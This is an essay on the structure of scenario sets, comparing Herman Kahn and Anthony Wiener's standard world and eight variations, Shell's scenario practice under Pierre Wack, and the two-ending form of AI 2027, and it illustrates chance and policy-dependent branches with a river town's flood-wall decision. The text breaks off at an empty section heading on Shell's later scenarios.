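# How scenario sets branch: Kahn and Wiener's variations, Shell's paired scenarios and AI 2027's two endings

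## What it means for scenarios to branch

A scenario is a description of how the future might go, written for people who must make a decision before they know what will happen. Military planners took up the technique in the middle of the twentieth century, and companies and governments followed. They rarely use just one scenario. A scenario set is two or more scenarios that their authors publish together for readers to compare. The scenarios in a set share some assumptions and differ on others. By looking at where and why they diverge, a reader can work out what the authors took as given, what they left to chance and what they thought somebody could still decide.

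Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes these scenarios as alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, some with more desirable outcomes than others. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, according to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which sets out one expected world and a list of variations on it.

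Planners at the oil company Shell began using scenarios in the early 1970s. Davis (2002), then head of Shell's scenario team, said in the talk *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* that Pierre Wack, who helped found the practice at Shell, counted Kahn's institute among his influences. Several of Shell's later sets contain two scenarios, with neither favoured over the other.

The AI Futures Project is a much younger American nonprofit, dating from October 2024 according to Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project*. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story about artificial intelligence that splits into two endings at a committee vote. In July 2026 the group published another scenario, *AI 2040*, which calls for delaying superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially everything)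 until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario differs from a forecast mainly in how much confidence people have in it. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a government guide to the method, reserves the words "prediction" and "forecast" for statements made with the most confidence. A projection is made with less confidence and may hold only if stated assumptions hold. A scenario is made with even less, but it must still be likely enough to deserve a busy person's attention.

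Davis gives a good example of the limits of forecasting. When monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream in Calcutta can know days ahead that high water is coming, because the rain has already fallen. Nobody can predict in this way how high the river will be in the worst week of the 2040s, or how many people will live beside it by then, so a planner who needs to think about the 2040s writes scenarios instead.

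Writers disagree about whether scenarios should predict. In response to the complaint that scenarios lose touch with reality, Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* points out that analysts do not use them to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, extends the word "scenario" to predictive work of this sort and notes that Kahn and Wiener would have rejected the usage.

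Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found considerable agreement on what a scenario is, although scholars have complained since the 1960s that there is none. They collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the literature, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words. The common definition is that a scenario is a plausible story about the future, belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives, and concerns outside forces that its writers and users typically do not control.

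That last item matters for branching because, if scenarios are about what nobody in the room controls, every fork in them is something that happens to the planners rather than something they decide. But Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on the school of scenario planning that grew up around Shell, so some of the agreement may reflect Shell's habits. The older tradition included decisions from the start. Kahn wanted scenarios to draw attention to the points where somebody decides, and the Hudson Institute text recommends them for giving analysts a feeling for "branching points dependent upon critical choices".

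A single story can show that a future is possible and how it might come about, but not which parts of the story matter. Adding a second story lets readers see what changed and what effect the change had, even when nobody can assign probabilities. In *The Structure of Scenarios*, Fioretti (2025) proposes looking at how alternatives connect to consequences: very different alternatives may lead to the same outcome, and alternatives that look alike may lead to very different ones.

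A scenario set also contains assumptions that are easy to miss. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program finds that most exercises use between two and seven scenarios, with three or four the usual advice, and so few scenarios can vary only a few uncertainties. Authors usually settle everything else with a single best guess, and anything that stays the same across the set is an assumption, even if nobody wrote it down.

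### Three drawings of one town

Suppose a river town's council has to decide whether to build a flood wall, and nobody knows whether a severe flood will come in the next twenty years. A council member who asks for scenarios could get at least three quite different things.

In Kahn and Wiener's structure, scenarios branch from a baseline, the future that the set treats as its reference case. For a river town planning twenty years ahead, the baseline might be the future the town expects, in which the population grows a little, the river behaves much as it has, and the old embankment holds. The other scenarios depart from it at various points. In one the climate turns wetter than expected, in another the town's main employer closes, and in a third a dam upstream fails. Readers judge each departure by how far it strays from the baseline. This structure is convenient because the town council can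 plan for the baseline and keep an eye on the rest. The danger is that, over time, the council may come to think of the baseline as what will happen.

Shell's paired scenarios describe two futures of equal standing and leave the decision to the reader. Both start from today and diverge at once, with no central scenario between them. For a council considering a flood wall, one scenario might have two dry decades in which newcomers arrive and builders cover the flood plain with houses. In the other, the river rises most winters, insurers pull out and the young leave. Neither scenario includes the wall, so the council asks whether building one would have been money well spent in each.

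Or she could get one story that splits, as *AI 2027* does. The story follows events month by month up to the evening of the council's vote. In one branch the council builds the wall, in the other it postpones the decision, and each branch continues to its own ending. Both endings share everything before the split, so any difference between them has to come from the split itself or from something the author added after it.

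A branch point is where two scenarios stop sharing a story. It can be a moment, such as the vote, or a condition, such as whether the coming decades are wet or dry. The thick-line drawing has one branch point for each thin line. The two equal worlds have a single branch point, at the left-hand edge. The split story also has one, but it comes late, on a specific date and in a room full of people.

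### Chance branches and policy-dependent branches

The drawings so far show where scenarios part. What makes them part is a separate matter, and a small decision tree brings it out. Put a square on the left of the page for the council's vote, with one line leaving it for "build" and one for "don't build". End each line in a circle, for the river, and let two more lines leave each circle, for "flood" and "no flood". Squares stand for choices and circles for luck. Suppose that the wall costs $8 million and always holds, and that a flood in the unprotected town does $50 million of damage. The tree then has four tips:

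| Council | River | Market square | Cost to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Floods | Dry | $8 million |
| Builds | No flood | Dry | $8 million |
| Doesn't build | Floods | Under water | $50 million |
| Doesn't build | No flood | Dry | Nothing |

Now suppose a writer publishes only two of these futures, one ending with a dry market square and the other with the square under water. If the council fails to build in both, the outcome depends only on the river. This is a chance branch, one settled by events the reader does not control. The sensible response is to prepare, for example by buying insurance or moving the town archive upstairs.

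If the river floods in both futures and only the vote differs, the branch is policy-dependent. This means that an identifiable choice by a government, a company or some other actor settles which future follows. The square would look the same at the end of each story as it did in the earlier version, but the reader would now conclude that the vote decides whether the town is flooded.

A writer who favors the wall could also mislead readers by pairing "builds, no flood" with "doesn't build, floods". The square is again dry in one ending and wet in the other, so the wall seems to have kept it dry, even though there was no flood in the ending where it was built. Readers of a set with two endings should therefore check whether anything besides the decision changes after the fork.

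Chance and policy are less separate than the squares and circles suggest, because the same branch can be a choice for one reader and chance for another. A councillor can change the vote, but for a baker who rents a shop on the square and has no seat on the council, the vote is much like a chance event. van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, draw a similar line for institutions, between surroundings that an institution can directly influence and surroundings that it cannot, and they admit that the line is "sometimes as vague as it is controversial". So a branch can depend on a policy that nearly everyone reading about it has no power to change. Very few readers of *AI 2027*, for example, will ever sit on a committee like the one in the story.

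### Exploring, recommending and forecasting on a condition

Scenarios also differ in purpose. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, without a claim that it should. A normative scenario describes a future that its authors want, or want to avoid. *Scenario types and techniques* sorts scenarios by whether the user asks what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Teaching material from Aalto University labels these three types predictive, explorative and normative.

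Normative scenarios often work backwards from a goal, a procedure planners call backcasting. The writer might start with a dry and prosperous town in twenty years' time and reason back to what the council has to do this spring. Backcasting is a good way to find out what a goal would require, but people who badly want the goal may be tempted to make it look easy. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program cites the Japanese navy's war games for the Battle of Midway as a striking case of this.

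Some authors say which kind they are writing. Shell states that its scenarios are not statements of what should happen, and AI Futures Project calls its *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". Such labels help, but they do not settle which kind a scenario is. Van Notten and colleagues grant that one can fairly call every scenario normative, since its developers' values and interests go into it. *AI 2027* mixes the two kinds. It disclaims any recommendation, yet a footnote explains that the second ending was harder to write because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. An ending written to reach a good outcome is at least partly normative, even if the team writes it honestly.

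A conditional forecast states what would probably follow if somebody made a given choice. For example, if the council builds the wall, the square will probably stay dry even in a severe flood. A policy-dependent branch is a pair of conditional forecasts, one for each choice. To decide whether to build, the council also needs to know how likely the flood is, because the two endings are the same whatever the likelihood. If the chance is one in five over the twenty years, going without a wall costs the town $10 million on average, more than the wall's $8 million. If the chance is one in ten, the average cost is $5 million, and on these figures alone the council should not build.

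The town example raises two questions about the real scenario sets. Kahn and Wiener, Shell's planners and the AI Futures Project all wrote for people with decisions to make, so the first question is where the important decision falls in each set and who makes it. The second is whether, when a branch depends on a policy, its two endings amount to an argument for that policy, as a councillor who reads them aloud just before the vote presumably hopes.

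## Kahn and Wiener: one expected world and its variations

In October 1965 the sociologist Daniel Bell opened the first working session of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000. In his *Preliminary Memorandum* to the members, Bell (1965) complained that American society had no adequate way of anticipating its problems, and so dealt with poverty, pollution and urban sprawl piecemeal. Herman Kahn was one of the 27 participants. He and Anthony Wiener wrote a paper for the commission, *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, which sets out their expected world and its variations in full in 28 pages. It appeared in the journal *Daedalus* in the summer of 1967, a few months before their book *The Year 2000*.

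According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Year 2000 and All That*, an essay from the time, at least four books about the year 2000 appeared in twelve months. Half a century later, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, still ranked Kahn and Wiener's book among the most famous and respected works of professional futurism.

Kahn and Wiener build their set of scenarios in four steps. They list the long trends they expect to continue, project those trends to the year 2000 without surprises, add detail until the projection describes a world, and then sketch eight other worlds that depart from it.

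### The multifold trend

Kahn and Wiener believe that Western societies have moved for centuries in several related directions that all come from "the rationalization and secularization of society". They sort this movement into thirteen trends, which they together call the multifold trend.

Culture becomes more "sensate", a word Kahn and Wiener borrow from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin for an outlook that is worldly and practical rather than religious or heroic. Middle-class and bureaucratic elites, who owe their position to merit, take charge. Scientific knowledge accumulates, and societies set up permanent institutions for research and innovation. Industry spreads, the population grows, and people become richer and have more leisure. They leave farming, fishing and mining, move to cities and spend longer at school. The capacity for mass destruction increases. The last two trends are that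 all these changes speed up and that they spread to more of the world.

In *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, a recorded lecture at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, Kahn said that some strands of the trend go back six hundred years and others nine hundred, which he rounded up to a thousand. He assumed that it would last another thirty years. He also said that it had ebbs and flows, which people caught in them would notice but he, from his "lofty position", did not much distinguish. The article counts Puritan England, Stalinism and Hitlerism among the currents that ran against the sensate trend without ending it. A trend that can survive all of these is probably real, but most people who plan are planning for a particular decade, and the trend is very little help in predicting what that decade will be like.

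The scientific strand comes with a list of a hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought almost certain by 2000. It includes lasers, "two-way pocket phones", programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night. The New York Review of Books objected that the list had "no more than amusement value" without an explanation of how Kahn and Wiener had chosen the items, though the reviewer exempted their projections of population and national income. The complaint is fair, since Kahn and Wiener themselves say they included the last fifty items partly to show how easy such a list is to produce.

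### A projection without surprises

Kahn and Wiener then quantify the trends by extrapolating population, literacy, gross national product (GNP), energy, military strength and similar variables. They choose extrapolations that fit both the multifold trend and current expectations. They call the result a surprise-free projection, which they define as one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

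Kahn and Wiener used theory and evidence about where growth was heading, as well as past figures, to project a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000. Extending the past figures in a straight line, which economists call a naive projection, gave about 7.2 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

The omissions from Kahn and Wiener's projection for the established nations are at least as informative as its contents. The projection contains no invasion, revolution, famine, persecution or depression. It also has no cheap doomsday weapons, revival of fascism, new mass religion or strengthened United Nations. Nor does it have China growing at 10% a year, which is close to the rate in China's official statistics for the last two decades of the century.

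Kahn and Wiener did not believe that the next thirty-three years would go like this. They warned that "it would be very surprising" if any period of that length passed without many political and technological surprises. This sounds like a contradiction, because the least surprising future would itself be very surprising.

A future without surprises can be more likely than any other single future and still probably not happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten surprises are possible before 2000, that each has a one in ten chance of happening, and that none affects the others. The chance that none of them happens is about 35%. The chance that a depression happens and nothing else on the list does is about 4%, and the same goes for each of the other nine surprises. The surprise-free future is therefore nine times as likely as any future with exactly one named surprise. With thirty possible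 surprises instead of ten, its chance falls to about 4%, but it is still the most likely single combination.

Kahn and Wiener give good evidence for their own warning by asking what a surprise-free projection would have looked like in 1900. It would have shown the West dominating the world, parliamentary government and Christianity established, and most Europeans confident of progress. Britain and France would have been losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. By 1933, a war had devastated Europe, five dynasties had fallen, the Soviet Union had risen and the Great Depression had begun. The next thirty-three years brought another world war, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, the Cold War and the end of most colonial rule. Kahn and Wiener concede that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this. The imagined 1900 projection is more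 accurate about gradual change, such as the shift of power toward the United States and Russia, than about sudden events, and the same is true of their own forecast for 2000.

### The standard world

Growth rates alone don't describe a world, so Kahn and Wiener combine their most likely predictions "into a more or less coherent whole" and add detail. The result is the standard world, the baseline of the set, which they describe as their "least improbable" future.

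In the standard world of 2000, North America, Japan and most of Western Europe have become postindustrial. Kahn and Wiener use the term for societies where income per head is about fifty times the preindustrial level, most people work in services, and businesses are no longer the main source of innovation. About half of all Americans live in three vast urban regions that Kahn and Wiener call Boswash, Chipitts and Sansan. Some 3.1 billion people live in six large, only partly industrialized countries, including China and India. Most poor countries are better off than they have ever been, but the absolute gap between them and the rich has widened "abysmally".

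Some of these figures are wide ranges. American GNP was about $692 billion in 1965. Kahn and Wiener's reasonable range for 2000, in the same dollars, runs from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, with their best estimate close to the top. So even the baseline includes futures in which Americans live very differently.

Kahn and Wiener single out one world, even though it will almost certainly turn out wrong, mainly for a practical reason. Looking decades ahead, they find the curve of probabilities nearly flat, so that no course of events seems much likelier than another. An analyst who waits for evidence that one future is likelier will end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey of medieval philosophy that starves between two equal heaps of hay. Kahn and Wiener therefore make "almost arbitrary choices" among plausible futures, and they admit that exploring predictions at all requires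 making them up to some extent. Since some choice is necessary, the surprise-free projection is the most natural place to begin.

Kahn and Wiener's second reason is that even a reader who does not believe in the standard world can use it "as a norm for comparison and disagreement". Bell had made a similar case to the commission. If the members wrote down a hypothetical future and the real one turned out differently, people in 2000 could look for whatever had intervened. He called this a "prospective experiment".

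Fred Charles Iklé, another member of the commission, also uses the donkey in the same issue of *Daedalus*, but his version is less helpful to Kahn and Wiener. He describes predictions that serve only to overcome indecision, and that must invent a difference when two futures look equally good. He adds that psychologists had found that people who choose between equally attractive options often exaggerate whatever favors their choice afterward and play down the rest. If he is right, a team that picks its baseline almost arbitrarily may well come to believe in it more than it did at first, and the rest of the study will make the choice look better.

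### Eight variations

The last step is to depart from the standard world. Kahn and Wiener describe eight canonical variations, "canonical" because the list is fixed and analysts can return to the same worlds from one study to the next. The variations fall into three families:

| Family | General character | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Fairly peaceful and prosperous; arms control and political coordination among nearly all powers | A. Stability-oriented<br>B. Development-oriented |
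| More inward-looking | Nearly as peaceful and prosperous; little arms control or coordination | A. Eroded Communist movement<br>B. Eroded democratic morale and some Communist dynamism<br>C. Dynamic Europe or Japan |
| Greater disarray | Troubled and violent; no large central war | A. Eroded Communist movement<br>B. Dynamic Communist movement and some erosion of democratic morale<br>C. Dynamic Europe or Japan |

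At the time, a "central war" meant a war between the superpowers. The inward-looking and disarray families have almost the same three members, so these six worlds form a small grid, with how orderly the world is on one axis and who has the momentum on the other.

The eight worlds differ from the standard one in conditions that last for years, and none is named for an event or a decision. Kahn and Wiener do not expect any of them to occur in pure form. Only a "Procrustean theory", they write, would try to define even the next ten or fifteen years by a single theme, since in reality one theme will alternate with another or several will compete. It is therefore a mistake to ask which of the eight came true, because each is a simplified case, meant to aid thinking, in which one tendency continues with few interruptions.

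Much stays the same in all eight variations. The ten major powers develop roughly along the curves of the surprise-free projection. Nearly every country's economy grows, and population growth usually slows. Merchant ships cross the seas without naval protection except in war or great crisis. The "old nations", Kahn and Wiener's term for about 55 countries that have existed fairly continuously since the First World War, see only a few minor border changes. Most of them need no military effort of their own to stay safe.

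Kahn and Wiener remark that one might reasonably expect an integrated world to grow faster than an inward-looking one, and an inward-looking world to grow faster than one in disarray. They consider this plausible but not inevitable, so they use the same growth assumptions throughout. As a result, a finance minister could not compare the families to estimate how much disarray would slow growth.

### One variation worked through

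In the second of the disarray worlds, Communist movements have the initiative and people in the democracies have lost some of their confidence. There is more violence and less cooperation than in the standard world, but the American and Soviet economies grow along roughly the same lines, and the superpowers do not fight an all-out war.

The article gives no cause for this world beyond the two conditions in its name, but the book adds short scenarios to illustrate the variations. As Millett explains, Kahn used "scenario" in its older sense of a hypothetical sequence of events, much like the synopsis of a play or film. The book has six such scenarios for the disarray family, including one that starts from the collapse of NATO, one about a Soviet political offensive in Europe, one about renewal within the Soviet bloc, and one in which the United States overcommits itself abroad and then withdraws.

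The book has two layers, variations and plots, which branch differently. The variations are states of the world, and several quite different plots can lead to the same state. People make decisions in the plots. In one, an American president overcommits and then withdraws, and a reader could argue about whether he should have. But his choices do not define the variation, because NATO's collapse could lead to the same world without any such president. Some of the book's illustrations have dates, including two pictures of eroded democracy set in 1975 and 1985, but the eight variations have none, so the book gives no date when the standard world becomes the disarray world.

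This makes it hard to call the variation either a chance branch or a policy-dependent one. An erosion of democratic morale comes from what millions of people do and think, including a few in high office, and no single choice determines whether it happens. For a government reading the set, it is mostly something to watch for and prepare against.

### What is left for policy

Kahn said in his lecture that since 1962 he had regarded the world as fairly stable, so that avoiding a major nuclear war was "almost" independent of policy choices. He had not believed this of the 1950s, his confidence was falling every year, and he did not mean it as an invitation to take chances. He concluded that if the next decade looked safe anyway, foreign policy should aim to make the decade after that safe, and people should judge policies by their long-run effects. But he admitted that nobody yet did long-range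 studies well enough to trust their guidance.

He also told a story about a friend who was drafting a speech for President Johnson. The first draft promised to limit the gap between rich and poor countries by the end of the century. No program could do that, so the next draft promised to decrease the gap, and the one after it promised to keep the gap from increasing. Those promises were impossible too. The only accurate version was a promise to slow the gap's growth, and Kahn asked whether anyone in the audience was willing to die on the barricades for that. He preferred to promise a tripling of income per head in Latin America by 2000, which he thought feasible if work began at once.

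In both versions the trend is already under way, and a government can at most push it a little one way or the other. The article treats policy in much the same way. Kahn and Wiener mark twenty-five of its hundred innovations as controversial, including centralized files of personal information, and note that many people would want governments to restrain or discourage them. They say that world stability depends partly on the willingness of the United States and the Soviet Union to "intervene judiciously", and that either could upset it by trying too hard or not hard enough. Officials face this question of degree every week, and it would be difficult to put to a vote. Bell's summary of the commission's aims adds that a society can anticipate problems and design "stand-by institutions" before it needs them.

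At the commission's closing session in October 1965, Kahn argued that someone who merely describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommends a policy. He was answering Iklé, who had brought up Atoms for Peace, an American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The government had adopted it in 1953 out of concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, but Iklé thought it had helped them spread. Kahn said that anyone who recommends a policy should check at least once or twice how it might go wrong. Experts had predicted that Atoms for Peace would spread weapons, but its promoters had never looked into the possibility. Harold Orlans, another member, doubted that anything could have delayed the spread by more than a year or two.

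The distinction fits the canonical variations well, since none of them recommends anything, but it fits less well with other remarks from the same session. Iklé had just reminded the members that prophecies can be self-fulfilling, as when the head of the Federal Reserve predicts a falling market and so causes one. A little later Kahn told them that it was "very easy to influence the government today". If officials listen that closely, describing their future to them also influences what they do, and a careless description can do harm. Kahn's point still holds in a weaker form. Someone who recommends a specific action must account for its effects, whereas someone who describes a world shares the blame with the people who decide how to respond.

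### Whose normal?

The most serious complaint against this structure is political. Treating one world as the standard and the rest as variations on it makes the standard world's social order look like the natural course of history and other arrangements look like disturbances.

Andersson (2012) puts this complaint in historical context in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, arguing that American forecasting in the 1960s was a form of modernization theory, the idea that all societies pass through similar stages on the way to something like the modern West. Its supporters wanted an intellectual alternative to Marxism, which had its own schema of future development. An East German political dictionary of 1967 defined futurology as the attempt of "bourgeois scientists and planners in imperialist states" to foresee the development of capitalism. Ossip Flechtheim, the exiled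 Marxist who had coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s, wanted to take the future away from both blocs and saw it as something for people to imagine and bring about. Critics like him rejected the predictions of nuclear strategists.

Andersson is writing about a whole movement, but much in Kahn and Wiener's article fits her account. Their baseline includes "bourgeois" elites and a trend toward everything in it becoming universal. Their list of surprises includes a stronger United Nations, along with famine and revolution. Some of the names they give their worlds, such as "integrated" and "disarray", also leave little doubt about which world the reader is supposed to prefer.

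Members of the commission also worried about baselines. Iklé was uneasy about focusing on a single one, and noted that a RAND Corporation forecast already looked foolish because it predicted defenses against long-range missiles for 2000, when they were due in 1967. Zbigniew Brzezinski had compared an American statement of national goals with a Soviet party program for 1985. He found both documents conservative, with only marginal adjustments to present trends, even though Soviet society was dedicated to revolution. Bell warns in his summary that a preoccupation with one picture may "foreclose alternative paths that might be socially desirable".

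Some evidence suggests that readers drop the conditions attached to a baseline. The oceanographer Roger Revelle told the commission about a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The man who organized the work had said this would hold only if the low birth rates of the Depression continued. Everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition, and by 1965 the population was already about 190 million. Readers may have treated Kahn and Wiener's book similarly. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, called the result a "multiple hypothesis" but also said that Kahn and Wiener thought the next 33 years would probably be politically stable. The *Daedalus* article presents such stability as an assumption, alongside a warning to expect surprises.

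The best reply is that authors who name no standard world still have one in mind, since they too hold most of the world constant. Kahn and Wiener at least published their expectations, so others could criticize them. They also saw problems in their standard world. They thought the drift toward an ever more sensate culture might have to stop or reverse for society to avoid profound change, and their book's chapter on postindustrial society has a section on alienation amid affluence. Shell's planners, who knew the Hudson Institute's work, later dropped the central scenario, and climate researchers have since disagreed over reference cases.

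This reply works well for assumptions that differ among the eight variations. A reader who thinks Kahn and Wiener were complacent about Communism or Western morale can turn to a world in which they assumed the opposite. The reply works less well for assumptions that all eight share, because the set contains no alternative to them. Kahn and Wiener expected East Germany to emerge as an intermediate power, and in every one of their worlds they assumed few and minor changes to the frontiers of the old nations. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries the next year. Two of the eight variations had an eroded Communist movement, but even those would not have prepared a planner for the new borders.

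## Shell: two worlds and no favourite

*Living in the Futures*, by Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, describes two planning efforts that the oil company began in 1965. One was a computer system called the Unified Planning Machinery, which Shell used to plan six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. For the other, Shell put Ted Newland, a company veteran, in a small cubicle at its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. Shell shut the computer system down in the early 1970s, but Newland's assignment grew into a scenario practice that still exists.

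In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined an exercise that Herman Kahn ran for large corporations at his Hudson Institute. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history that draws on Wack's papers, the exercise produced essentially two worlds. One was a "standard" world of harmony, organized around free trade and markets. The other was a "world of internal contradictions", with growing tension, protectionism and state direction of the economy. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes the same pair.

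Shell renamed the standard world Belle Époque. In it, growth continued, there was no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies dominated world trade by the end of the century. In the other world, governments regulated the oil industry, and the big oil companies declined and disappeared as the big coal companies had. Andersson places both worlds in Shell's first exercise in 1967. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) places them after 1974, and its dating deserves some weight because Cornelius was Shell's chief economist when he co-wrote it. Shell may have used the names twice.

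Shell's version of Kahn's standard world had one alternative instead of eight variations. Few people at an oil company would have had trouble choosing between the two, because the company flourished in one and died in the other. Shell's planners took more than twenty years to settle on pairs of equal standing, and their most famous scenarios, from the early 1970s, were unequal.

### Sorting the certain from the uncertain

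Wack distrusted forecasts because they are often right for years and then fail when a company most needs a warning. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of two articles he wrote for the *Harvard Business Review* after he retired, argues that this happens because forecasters expect tomorrow to resemble today. In one of his examples, in 1978 a large, well-respected oil company forecast a range for future oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

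Wack's own first attempt at scenarios also failed. Shell's two obvious uncertainties in France were how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would liberalize an oil regime that favored national companies. Two answers to each question gave four scenarios, which led to four simple, conflicting strategies that nobody could use to decide anything. Wack calls such scenarios "first-generation". They put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knows about, such as whether oil will cost $20 or $40 a barrel, and give managers no basis for judging between them.

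Wack then began to separate what he called predetermined elements from what was uncertain. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. In an example that Davis also used, once monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood downstream belongs in every scenario, and a set that includes one future with the flood and one without it is wrong. Scenarios should differ only on the critical uncertainties that remain.

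This gives planners a rule for where to put a branch, which Kahn and Wiener did not really have. They held population and economic growth roughly constant because they expected the trends to continue. Wack wanted planners to point to something that had already happened and trace its effects. But a planner who mistakes an open question for a settled one will leave a possible future out of every scenario in the set. Wack knew this, and thought errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning.

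Shell's central planners had to relearn the French lesson. Their experimental set of 1971 contained four scenarios. The first was surprise-free in Kahn and Wiener's sense, and the planners took it almost whole from the Unified Planning Machinery. In the second, the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take. In the third, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced some of the oil. Top managers listened politely but had no idea what to do with the scenarios. They were used to uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling a hole. But they had geology to help them reason about drilling, and the four scenarios gave them nothing comparable.

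The planners therefore asked how much oil each producing country had and how much money it could usefully spend at home. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for funds, but limited reserves. Saudi Arabia had the reserves, but under most assumptions it would soon earn more than it could spend. Wack reports that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. A government that earns more from oil than it can usefully spend has good reason to leave some in the ground, particularly when inflation is eroding its bank deposits. Oil companies expected the Saudis to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but Wack's team concluded that no Saudi government could do so in good conscience.

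Meanwhile, the consuming countries' oil imports had grown by about one million barrels a day each year for a long time, then by two million, and were about to grow much faster. Japan's economy was expanding by 11% or 12% a year and its demand for oil by about 20%. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a collision between these two developments as predetermined. The team was still uncertain about when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would react.

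### A future that needed three miracles

In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. According to Shell's own forty-year history of its scenarios, people who were there remember an enthralling three-hour performance. The history describes the scenarios as a river that forks into two streams, each of which divides into three.

The first stream, the A family, had an oil supply disruption in 1975, when oil companies and producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement. Its three scenarios differed in who dealt with the problem: private companies, governments or nobody. In the second stream, the B family, the world somehow had enough energy. Most Shell managers already believed in something like it. Wack sums up their outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets".

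Wack wrote the B scenarios to show Shell's managers what they would have to believe. One needed about ten years of low growth to keep demand within supply, although a boom was already starting and no government would tolerate the unemployment. Another had everyone muddle through, with producers and consumers behaving reasonably, and Wack admits that his team could not rationally justify it. The third, B3, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, kept the expected future intact, with enough oil for everybody.

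The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff thought there was a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but the scenario needed them in every province at once. If there were five provinces (an invented number) and the outcomes were independent, the chance of succeeding in all five would be about one in four hundred. The second miracle was political, since the producing countries would have to run down their only valuable resource to suit their customers. The third was luck, because the scenario left no spare capacity and would fail if there were a war in the region, a serious accident or an unusually high peak in demand.

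Wack put a baseline to good use by giving managers the future they already expected and listing the conditions it depended on, so that they could see for themselves how unlikely it was. He thought a surprise-free scenario was essential, even though such scenarios rarely come true, because people who find nothing familiar in a set of scenarios will feel threatened and reject the whole set.

Shell's planners had a favourite in 1972, in the sense that they thought they knew which family of scenarios would happen. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Newland and Wack avoided probabilistic forecasts and asked only that scenarios be plausible. But Wack writes that the A family "emerged as the most likely outcome", and that the B family was meant to destroy the assumptions of people who thought otherwise.

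Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the scenarios over the following months. He decided that his job was to change how managers saw the world, and that a well-made document was worth little if it did not do that. In the 1973 version, the planners made the disruption itself the surprise-free scenario and replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. They did not believe in either, but it took about five years to bring a new facility into service and about fifteen to pay for one, so the phantoms let Shell measure how much it would regret preparing too early.

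War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. Shell's history credits the scenarios with gains of billions of dollars, because the company had sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. But Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the practice, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, and they include the oil crisis in that judgment. Wack had the mechanism largely right and the date wrong by about two years. That is still impressive, but it is better evidence for the value of his study of the oil producers than for the value of writing scenarios in sets.

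### How many worlds

Wack came to think six scenarios "far too many". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of his two articles in the *Journal of Management Development*, reports that he later advised never using more than four, and ideally three. One should be the surprise-free view, which he included to show how fragile current assumptions were. The other two should be worlds that work differently, not just ones that end with a higher or lower number.

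He warned against using three scenarios that vary along a single scale, because managers will assume the middle one is the most likely. Two scenarios, one optimistic and one pessimistic, are not much better, because managers will pick a point halfway between them. Either way, they end up with a single forecast, which the scenarios were supposed to replace.

Shell's 1977 set had three scenarios: "Carter Miracle", in which the new American president restored confidence, "Convalescence", in which the economy recovered slowly, and "Relapse", in which inflation rose sharply. A busy manager would probably have chosen "Convalescence", the middle one. Wilkinson and Kupers say that sets of three, common by the mid-1970s, did tempt managers to treat the middle scenario as their best guess, and that two scenarios became the norm from 1989. Two were also easier to use and remember.

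The change removed the middle scenario, but also the surprise-free view that Wack had wanted to keep. Managers no longer saw their own expectations among the scenarios, so they had to notice for themselves where the two worlds differed from what they believed. The new form was also easy to copy. At an anniversary celebration described in strategy+business, Napier Collyns, a veteran of Shell's team, pointed out that the original insights had come from years of research and many drafts, while elsewhere the method had shrunk to a workshop of three or four days.

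### New Frontiers and Barricades

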